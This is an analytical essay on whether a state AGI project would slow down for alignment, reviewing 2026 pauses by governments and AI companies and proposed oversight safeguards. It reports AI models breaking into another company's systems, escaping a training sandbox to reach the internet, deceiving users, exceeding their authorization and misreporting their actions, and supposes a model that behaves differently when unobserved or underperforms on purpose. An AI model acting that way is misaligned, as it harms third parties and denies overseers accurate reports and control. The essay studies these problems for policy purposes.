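AI experts and security practitioners seem to worry about different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to each choose three main concerns from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5 per cent. Security practitioners also put misuse by adversaries first, but their next most common concerns were disinformation, insecure AI systems and people ceding decisions to AI. A state project might guard well against foreign misuse while increasing the concentration of power that many AI experts fear.

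### Officers and civilians

The published survey results do not separate officers from civilians, but political scientists have studied for decades which group is more cautious about war. Richard Betts, in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), found that American military leaders were seldom more eager than civilian officials to intervene abroad, but usually wanted to use more force once a war had begun.

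Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi found a similar pattern over a much longer period in *Choosing Your Battles* (2004). The United States started fewer military disputes when more of its political leaders were veterans, but it used more force in those it did start. Todd Sechser's *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (2004) compared many countries and found, less reassuringly, that states with weaker civilian control of the armed forces were more likely to start disputes.

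Starting a war is very different from training an AI model, so these studies are only a rough guide. If the American pattern carried over, officers might advise against entering a race for AGI but resist anything that slowed them down once the country had entered it. Strategic Air Command's resistance to locks on its weapons fits this pattern fairly well.

### Caution in the Chinese military

How careful an American project can be depends partly on how careful China's armed forces are. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, examines 59 Chinese-language articles by defence experts. Many of the experts doubted that the military had the data, networks and testing methods it needed. They also worried that AI systems would be untrustworthy or escalate a crisis. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should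 control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to distrust weapons that act without orders, because it insists on absolute control of the armed forces. But this is again a demand for visible obedience, which need not lead to a search for hidden faults. Writers in military journals also don't decide what to buy, and some may stress problems to win funding for solving them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2026 review of Chinese military procurement documents that found sustained interest in using AI to detect American ships and satellites.

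If Chinese caution is real, and American officials believe it is, an American project could take more time over alignment without being overtaken. More than half of the officials surveyed expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 per cent expected it to reduce that risk. However, 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI weapons.

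## What governments and companies did when safety and speed conflicted in 2026

In 2026, officials and company managers each had to choose between safety and speed several times. Their choices are better evidence of how they might behave than opinions and incentives are.

The reasons for the delays matter as much as their length. A government or company may hold back a model because criminals could use it (misuse), because a rival state could obtain it (foreign access), or because it does things nobody asked for (misalignment). A security agency would worry about criminals and foreign spies anyway, because stopping them is part of its mission, so only a delay over misalignment is direct evidence that an institution would slow down for alignment.

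| What happened | Who decided | How long | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 12 June to 1 July | Misuse and foreign access |
| OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 26 June to about 8 July | Probably misuse |
| OpenAI paused some training | OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Misuse and misalignment |
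| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | OpenAI | Until 28 August | Misuse and misalignment |
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | A model that exceeded its limits |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No release, but a successor came out in November | Misalignment |

### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and those working for Anthropic (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

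According to *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026), officials feared that people could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) adds that Washington was worried about misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Neither fear was about misalignment, since a model that did exactly what its user wanted would have been at least as dangerous in a spy's hands as a misaligned one.

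After two weeks, the department let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Cody writes that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 18 days of controls made the models safer. Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

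The administration's motive is also in doubt, because it was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but gives this one little benefit of the doubt. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees with Anthropic that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls the way this government did it "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

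Whatever their motive, officials took two of the country's best models off the market during what they call a race with China. They would not have done this if they had cared only about speed. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned that such moves could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

### Access before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on testing the most advanced models. It asks developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, so officials can look for flaws. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

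An earlier draft of the order went further, reportedly allowing 90 days for review. In the spring Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting AI models "just like an FDA drug". Trump was due to sign the draft in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony because of concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to Just Security. If the 90-day figure is right, fear of China helped cut the review time by two-thirds, although it did not stop the order altogether.

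Although the new system was nominally voluntary, OpenAI soon limited a release because, Sam Altman said, the government had asked it to. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company did not want this process to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

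A White House official denied that the White House approves model releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. But two other people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and organizations could use the latest models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, because any company that considered refusing would remember what had happened to Anthropic.

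Klare sees the June executive order and Memorandum 11, taken together, as a turn toward caution. He thinks several events changed the administration's mind, including evidence that advanced models had bypassed their developers' restrictions. That would be encouraging for alignment, because it suggests that officials respond to signs of misalignment as well as to foreign threats.

However, the government's test seems narrower than its concerns. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order has national security agencies build a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities. A model could deceive its users and still fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking. The agencies may also test for deception, but nobody outside them can check.

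That is partly because the administration has withheld the details. It reportedly completed the testing framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, lists some of the unknowns, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

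Officials have a good reason to hide the exact test questions, but that reason does not apply to the rules for choosing models or for appealing against a decision. Conner worries that a president could use secret rules to favour political allies or a company his family had invested in. Secret rules would also make it hard to tell whether a delay was for safety or for some other purpose.

### Restraint over other people's models

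In all these cases, the government delayed models that private companies had built. When the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5, Anthropic lost sales and its customers could no longer use the model. No official missed a deadline or had to tell Congress that an expensive public project was late.

The government was in a hurry to use such models itself. Between the executive order and the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Memorandum 11, which directed security agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view inside the White House that the agencies were moving too slowly. Keeping powerful models away from adversaries and getting them quickly to American agencies are both ways of trying to win, and an administration could do both without being willing to pause a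 model of its own.

The NSA's request that companies stop AI research on code-breaking has the same limitation, because there is no public sign that the agency stopped its own. Better evidence would be a case where an agency postponed a powerful AI system it had built because it feared the system was misaligned, even though its own deadline was at risk. No such case from 2026 is publicly known.

### The September Accord

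On 29 September, technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the Accord is not limited to systems much smarter than people.

In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they have standards to check against.

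The Accord has not delayed any model, and neither deadline specifies when a company would have to stop training. It may be most useful for getting warnings to people who can act on them. An auditor who finds that managers have ignored a safety team does not depend on those managers for promotion, though the company still pays for the audit. All six signatories are companies, so if the government took over their work, it would have to decide whether to let auditors into its own project, and it could classify what they found.

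### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's reasons for stopping were closer to the fear of losing control. In the summer some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, though no one at OpenAI intended it. On 7 August OpenAI also said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

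On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks so that it could strengthen the closed environments where it trains models and extend its monitoring. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Altman wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

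The measures required substantial computing power and could interrupt work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. When an alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments before other research, so in this case the delay did not set back alignment research.

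The pauses were short, though. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations, with wider access to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release began less than four weeks after the company said it was slowing the model down.

The new security soon failed too, when a research model exploited a misconfiguration in September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, these models now train without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

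Three weeks after training resumed, the outside safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* also reports that the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents. The vulnerabilities may have been minor, but they suggest that OpenAI restarted training before it had found them all.

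OpenAI chose when to stop, what to fix and when the fixes were good enough. No outsider could have prevented it from resuming a day later if a rival had released a better model. The public relied mostly on OpenAI's account of what it had paused. The August pause seems to have been over, or nearly over, when the company announced it.

Outside pressure did influence the choice, however. The victim, Hugging Face, was another company with good reason to complain, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A security agency whose model broke into someone else's computers might face less pressure, particularly if the victim was a foreign government and the agency could keep the incident secret.

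OpenAI also slowed down alone, days after its closest competitor said it saw no need to. This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's view that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone, but only for delays of a few weeks.

### The model OpenAI shelved

The clearest case of misalignment delaying a release was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and that the model went beyond what users had asked without checking back.

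Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes press reports of cases in which the model did not accurately disclose actions it had taken.

The delay was a sacrifice for OpenAI, which had a release date and a developer conference coming up. It also shows that companies do not always let commercial pressure override the staff who test for alignment. The delay was fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

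But customers would have noticed many of these faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the model. A programmer who asks an AI agent to fix one file, and finds that it changed ten and reported only one, will complain or switch to a competitor. A model that deceived its testers better might have passed the same tests and been released on time.

Cancelling a release does not remove all the danger either, because a company can still train and use the model itself. Jain said OpenAI wanted internal development to be safe too, but stressed the "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. OpenAI seems to recognize the danger of the earlier stages. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing frontier reinforcement learning. In November it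 began requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff.

### Anthropic's decision not to stop alone

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped the commitments that required it to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Time also reported that the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

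This reasoning fits the race models. Its weakness is that Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply, and a company with a strong rival can nearly always find a reason to think it isn't clearly ahead.

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need one as long as the safeguards described in a 186-page risk report held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right, since OpenAI paused partly because of failures in its own security. But when METR reviewed the report in November, it found that Anthropic had understated how much its AI development was accelerating.

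On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that its organizers also cited the February decision. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably agreed more that Anthropic was inconsistent than on what it should do.

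Anthropic could answer that it wants everyone to slow down together. In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI also supports international rules on when development should slow or stop. This position is coherent, but a security agency could take the same one. Its director could say that he favoured a joint pause with China and would keep going until China agreed. Under its current policy, Anthropic is little more willing to stop alone than a cautious agency might be.

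### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading companies' models, sometimes before release. It publishes much of its safety research and gives away Inspect, the software it developed to run such tests.

Some of the institute's findings are unwelcome to the companies whose cooperation it needs. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026 by Hackenburg and colleagues, a team from the institute and Oxford, reported that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds. Over the summer the institute reported 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. Other researchers and developers can use such reports to look for the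 same behaviour, but they can't use a classified American benchmark that way.

The institute's civilian status probably helps, since most of its work can be read without a security clearance and it can recruit researchers who want to publish. But civilian status doesn't fully explain the difference. The US Commerce Department is also civilian, and in June it withdrew Anthropic's models without clearly explaining to the public what would make them safe enough to return.

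The institute is also closer to the intelligence agencies than its home department suggests. When the government set up the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board. In February 2025 the institute changed the word "Safety" in its name to "Security" and put more emphasis on crime and national security, but it kept publishing. Security bodies can publish too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, regularly issues technical advice, though GCHQ keeps most of its work secret.

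The institute's task seems a better explanation than its civilian status. It tests models but does not build its own frontier models, so a bad result does not embarrass its managers or set back a project they promised to deliver. Britain has no state AGI project to protect either. If ministers told the institute to build an AGI before China did, its staff would still be civilians, but reporting that the system had deceived its testers would mean admitting their own failure, and publishing the report might help a rival.

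The institute tests models without building them, so it cannot order a company to stop. It also depends on companies to give it access to unreleased models, and on the US government not to block that access. The Commerce Department's June order covered all foreign nationals, which on a plain reading included British government testers. Conner also lists as unanswered whether the secret American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's testers could be unable to examine a model until it was on sale.

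## Who could order a delay, and on what evidence

The delays of 2026 all affected models that companies had built. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a government deciding whether to delay its own model. The alignment test results are ambiguous, three more months would give more confidence, and new intelligence indicates that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He asks what the leaders should do but doesn't answer. Their decision would depend on who had the power to order a delay and what that person had heard.

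### From the researcher to the President

Suppose a researcher in a state project runs 100 tests on the current model. In four of them, the model behaves differently once it finds a sign that nobody is recording it. She can't explain why, and asks for three months to find out.

She might easily have missed it. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, nobody identified it as responsible until several days later, according to *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model may also do badly on purpose in tests of its abilities.

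The researcher's team leader has to fit the week's results onto one page. He writes that the model passed 96 per cent of its tests and that the team is looking into some anomalies. Everything on the page is true, but he leaves out the request for a three-month delay.

A programme manager who has promised a date for the next training run can block a safety warning without rejecting it, by asking for more tests or by keeping the result inside one security compartment. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that, without strong safeguards, a project's incentives will favour staff whose safety assessments are less cautious.

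In today's Department of War, the warning would then go to Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, before it reached the deputy secretary. Michael also receives the monthly progress reports on the Pace-Setting Projects, so he would be judging a request for delay while checking how quickly other projects were progressing.

Intelligence about China could reach the President much faster than a researcher's doubts about a model's alignment. Since 1959 the US government has had a system called CRITIC for sending urgent warnings to the President and other senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in its first year it cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department now holds drills that aim for under ten minutes. Researchers have no such channel, so the President could be comparing an hour-old report about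 China with a doubt about alignment that several managers had summarized.

He might still hear the full warning and overrule it. If he accepted it, his order to stop would have to pass back down the chain of command. In February 2026 the GAO warned that Michael had little guarantee that the research the armed services fund themselves matches his priorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026). A pause in the main project might not stop a smaller team elsewhere in the department.

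### What three months are worth

Invented numbers can illustrate the decision. Suppose the project's own safe success is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a rival's victory v. Going ahead carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A three-month delay cuts that risk to 10 per cent but gives the rival a 15 per cent chance of winning first.

Going ahead is worth 0.80. The delay is worth

0.15v + (0.85 × 0.90) = 0.765 + 0.15v.

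The delay is worth 0.84 if v is 0.5, so the leader should wait, but only 0.765 if v is 0, so the leader should go ahead. Waiting becomes the better choice once v rises above about 0.23. In the race model, that threshold is equivalent to an enmity of about 0.77 if the rival's system is certain to be safe.

A leader less intent on winning can still choose wrongly because of bad information. With v at 0.5, going ahead looks better if intelligence officials put the rival's chance above 25 per cent. It also looks better if managers soften the researcher's 20 per cent risk estimate to less than about 13 per cent, assuming the delay would still halve the risk.

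| What the leader believes | Going ahead | Delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures, with v at 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | Delay |
| The same, but v is 0 | 0.80 | 0.77 | Go ahead |
| The same, but the rival's chance is 30% | 0.80 | 0.78 | Go ahead |
| The same, but the risk is 12% and the delay halves it | 0.88 | 0.87 | Go ahead |
| v is 0.4, the rival's chance is 20%, and the risk is 17% and the delay halves it | 0.83 | 0.81 | Go ahead |

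In the last row, none of the three changes alone would have altered the decision. A warning can fail because several people each slanted their part of the evidence slightly.

If the rival's chance really is 30 per cent, though, going ahead is the right choice on these values, so the calculation doesn't prove that delay is always better. It also leaves out a benefit of waiting, since the three months might reveal a worse problem and give the leader a reason to wait longer.

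The risk of catastrophe and the rival's chance of winning are matters of fact, even if nobody has a proven way to estimate them. Setting v is a value judgement, which elected leaders should make in a democracy. Better evidence can correct a leader's mistakes about the facts, but it won't delay a project whose leader thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe.

### How good the evidence about China is

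*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses how to secure a national project, asserts that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or other access there. This might well raise a leader's estimate of China's chances, but it doesn't show that China has the latest weights, or enough chips to make good use of them. And if Chinese spies can steal the next model too, going ahead would give China a stronger system that might be misaligned.

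American officials may not have a firm estimate of how far behind China is in AI. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth what the Pentagon's estimate was and how well it could measure the gap. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), from Banks's office, contains the letter.

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how estimates can be too low or too high. Banks wrote that it had surprised much of the national security community. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the panic that followed its R1 model in January 2025 an overreaction, because later analysis suggested that existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. Officials who have just been surprised are likely to be receptive to the next alarming report.

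### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralized AGI project. She based them partly on semi-structured interviews with an unstated number of AI safety and governance experts, and borrowed many details from nuclear regulation, aviation and manufacturing. She takes no position on whether such a project should exist. Nobody has tried the features together, so the evidence for them comes mostly from analogy.

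| Safety feature | Failure it addresses | How a determined leader could ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports and a dissent channel | Managers soften or block a warning | Read the warning and carry on |
| Rules for pausing | Nobody who sees the danger can stop the work | Approve an immediate restart |
| A board with legal power over major steps | The leader overrules a sound warning | Appoint members who agree |
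| Internal audit and a separate risk team | The builders judge their own work | Restrict access or cut staff |
| An intelligence division separate from the builders | An inflated threat | Ask someone else for an estimate |
| A project to verify international agreements | A pause depends on trusting the rival | Never open negotiations |
| A plan for AI-run research | Development outruns human oversight | Raise the limit on how much AI may speed up the work |

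Under the pause rules, even a junior researcher could halt a training run through one designated contact. She would have to justify the halt within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production lines pull a cord to stop the line. A spy could also use the pause rules to halt training, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. Neither version would help much in Aschenbrenner's case, where the researcher needs three months and has only ambiguous evidence.

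The board would do more, because a supermajority of its members would have to approve each major step. If unclear evidence divided them, the default would be to pause. Suppose a board has five members, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of voting to go ahead. The step would pass 84 per cent of the time under a simple majority rule, but only 53 per cent of the time if four votes were required. Real members would influence one another, so the effect would probably be smaller.

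The board's decisions would then depend on who sits on it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts, confirmed by the Senate and perhaps with limits on how many can come from one party. But she concedes that nobody agrees on what counts as expertise in AI risk. She cites a survey in which most AI experts had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had were more worried. A President could therefore fill the board with distinguished scientists who were likely to vote his way. He might also remove members who didn't. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of her models for the board, years before Hanson's term ended.

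Critics could also fairly object that it is undemocratic for unelected experts to stop a project the President thinks the country needs. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to answer this objection by limiting the board to technical safety and leaving strategy to others. She admits that the two overlap, since fear of a rival may affect how much risk the board's members tolerate.

She wants to separate the intelligence division from the builders because builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. But intelligence officials can also have an interest in what their estimates show. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the White House's new AI task force, which formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force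 is not building an AGI, so their leading it does not breach her rule, and it may help that one official hears about both kinds of danger. But the President would hear about the foreign threat and about AI oversight partly from the same person.

### Safety staff and reviewers outside the programme

If safety staff report to someone outside the programme, the programme's manager cannot suppress their warnings or decide their promotions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly has a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review technical dissent, and the objector can appeal.

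A leader can weaken such staff without arguing against safety, as happened at the Pentagon's operational test office. Hegseth justified the cuts there as a way to reduce "bureaucratic overhead", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The GAO found that a work stoppage on one support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. A contractor, not the department, runs the database that holds the data. The GAO also found that a loss of secure workspace made it harder for the office to oversee classified programmes.

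This matters for an AGI project because most of its work would be classified. The GAO suggested further consideration of whether the office needs an explicit requirement to oversee classified programmes. Without one, a leader could leave the project off the oversight list.

Staff who think the system has failed could go to Congress or an inspector general, but the law protects them unevenly. It protects government contractors when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger would be hard to prove when experts dispute an AI's risks. The researcher with four odd results in 100 tests would probably fail to prove it. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up made a catastrophe less likely.

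Outside reviewers with security clearances could catch a mistaken assumption that everyone inside the project shares. But sponsors usually choose the questions, as the JASON group found, so a leader could ask reviewers whether a test was well designed and never ask whether to delay. Suitable reviewers may also be scarce. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests organizations such as METR and Redwood Research, partly because a state project might already have drafted most of the companies' researchers.

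### Conditions fixed in advance

A leader who decides in advance what evidence would justify a delay doesn't have to decide after an alarming report arrives, when it is tempting to explain the warning away.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, including several that a US national project would have to answer before it could set such conditions. These include how to measure the American lead, how the project could recognize that its own strategy was too dangerous, and what safety plan would let it either build an aligned system or discover in time that it could not. These questions address the risk that nobody has defined what would justify stopping. A leader could ignore them by leaving them with a working group until after the training run.

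Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they want an international halt. They rate the risk of losing control as high in a national project and equally high if companies carry on much as they do now, so on their view moving AGI from companies to the state would not by itself reduce that risk. They rate the national project as having a lower risk of misuse but a higher risk of war. These ratings are their own judgements, and people who think alignment is easier would give different ones.

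The conditions for a delay have to cover unclear results like those in Aschenbrenner's case, because a rule that stops the project only when a model fails a test would not apply to them. Hastings-Woodhouse would put the burden of proof on the builders. They would present a safety case to the board before training, after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to new systems. If the evidence was too ambiguous to support the safety case, the project would wait.

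She also thinks nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects pauses would be necessary. The main practical difficulty is that a strict rule could stop the project for years, and a leader who feared China would be under great pressure to loosen it.

The length of a delay also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American standard that requires a nuclear reactor's design to make a large core meltdown less likely than once in 10,000 years. In the illustrative calculation, the risk is still 10 per cent after three months. Even a limit of 5 per cent would rule out both of the leader's options and require a longer delay.

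A determined leader could change the conditions when they became inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. A President can replace his own orders but would need Congress to change a law, although a law may allow exceptions.

The deputy secretary can waive the review of an autonomous weapon when there is an "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about a waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives its reasons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A similar rule for an AGI project would stop a leader from overriding a pause in secret. But 30 days is a third of the delay in Aschenbrenner's example, and the training run could be well under way before Congress heard about the override.

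Publishing the safety case, as Kokotajlo proposes, would let outsiders find errors and would show voters how much risk their leaders were accepting. A leader could still publish an edited version after making the decision, or classify the ambiguous results. Existing reporting rules would not help much. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and public versions follow within 60 days with sensitive material removed. Those reports would usually come too late to affect a three-month decision.

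### Agreements with rivals

Most of these safeguards are meant to inform a leader or restrain one. An agreement with China could also make delay acceptable to a leader who cared only about winning, because delaying would carry less risk of falling behind.

In the illustrative calculation, a leader with a v of 0 goes ahead because the delay gives the rival a 15 per cent chance. If an agreement reduced that chance to 10 per cent, the delay would be worth 0.81 and even this leader should wait. Better alignment research could have the same effect without an agreement. If it cut the risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent in three months, the delay would again be worth 0.81.

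The agreement would work only if each side could check on the other. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a verification project at a government laboratory such as Sandia, outside the secret core of the AGI project, so that the verification staff could work with other countries. She points to 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor each other's nuclear explosions. One option is to build limits into AI chips that block forbidden computations. Some researchers think convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, so a government that began only when its tests looked ambiguous would be far too late.

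If the United States did pause, she thinks it should tell China, share evidence of the danger if possible, and open treaty talks. The risk is that a hostile rival might see the pause as a chance to catch up. A leader who didn't want an agreement could refuse to talk, or accuse the other side of cheating and withdraw.

Even some politicians who are hawkish on China have considered talks. In a May 2026 letter about Anthropic's Mythos model, Banks (2026) asked which policies the United States would want for its own security and should also discuss with China, "even if we knew they would cheat". A pause could be one of them if officials thought their own system was dangerous enough. In the calculation, for example, the delay is worthwhile with v at 0.5 even though China does not pause.

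### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to prepare the military for AGI. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must develop a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI. It must also examine how people could override such systems and study what America's adversaries are doing.

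The law gives the committee no power to halt anything. The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public. It expires at the end of 2027.

As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met, according to Basumallik and colleagues. No announcement seems to have followed by early December, less than two months before the report is due. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step, so the committee may be working without any public notice. It has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members could delegate the work to subordinates, who would write a report that satisfied Congress but avoided the hardest disagreements.

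The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, co-chair it. Most of the other named members run the armed services, buy equipment, manage money or promote technology. One heads the AI office, which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 18 November, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The law does not name the director of the operational test office or reserve a seat for an independent scientist. The Secretary can add representatives of other parts of the department, so he could give the test office a seat.

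Congress has so far shown more interest in China than in the Pentagon's own systems. The March letter published by Senator Jim Banks's office suggested six areas for the committee to examine, all concerning China. They included ways to detect secret Chinese AI projects, which could help verify an agreement, but not how the Pentagon would know if an American system was misaligned.

The same law created a second team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. It has until June 2027 to design its method and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems that the department uses only for research and has not yet deployed. An AGI in training would fall under both exclusions. Unless Congress or the Pentagon extends the rules to cover such systems, the team would not have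 to assess it until the department had put it into use.
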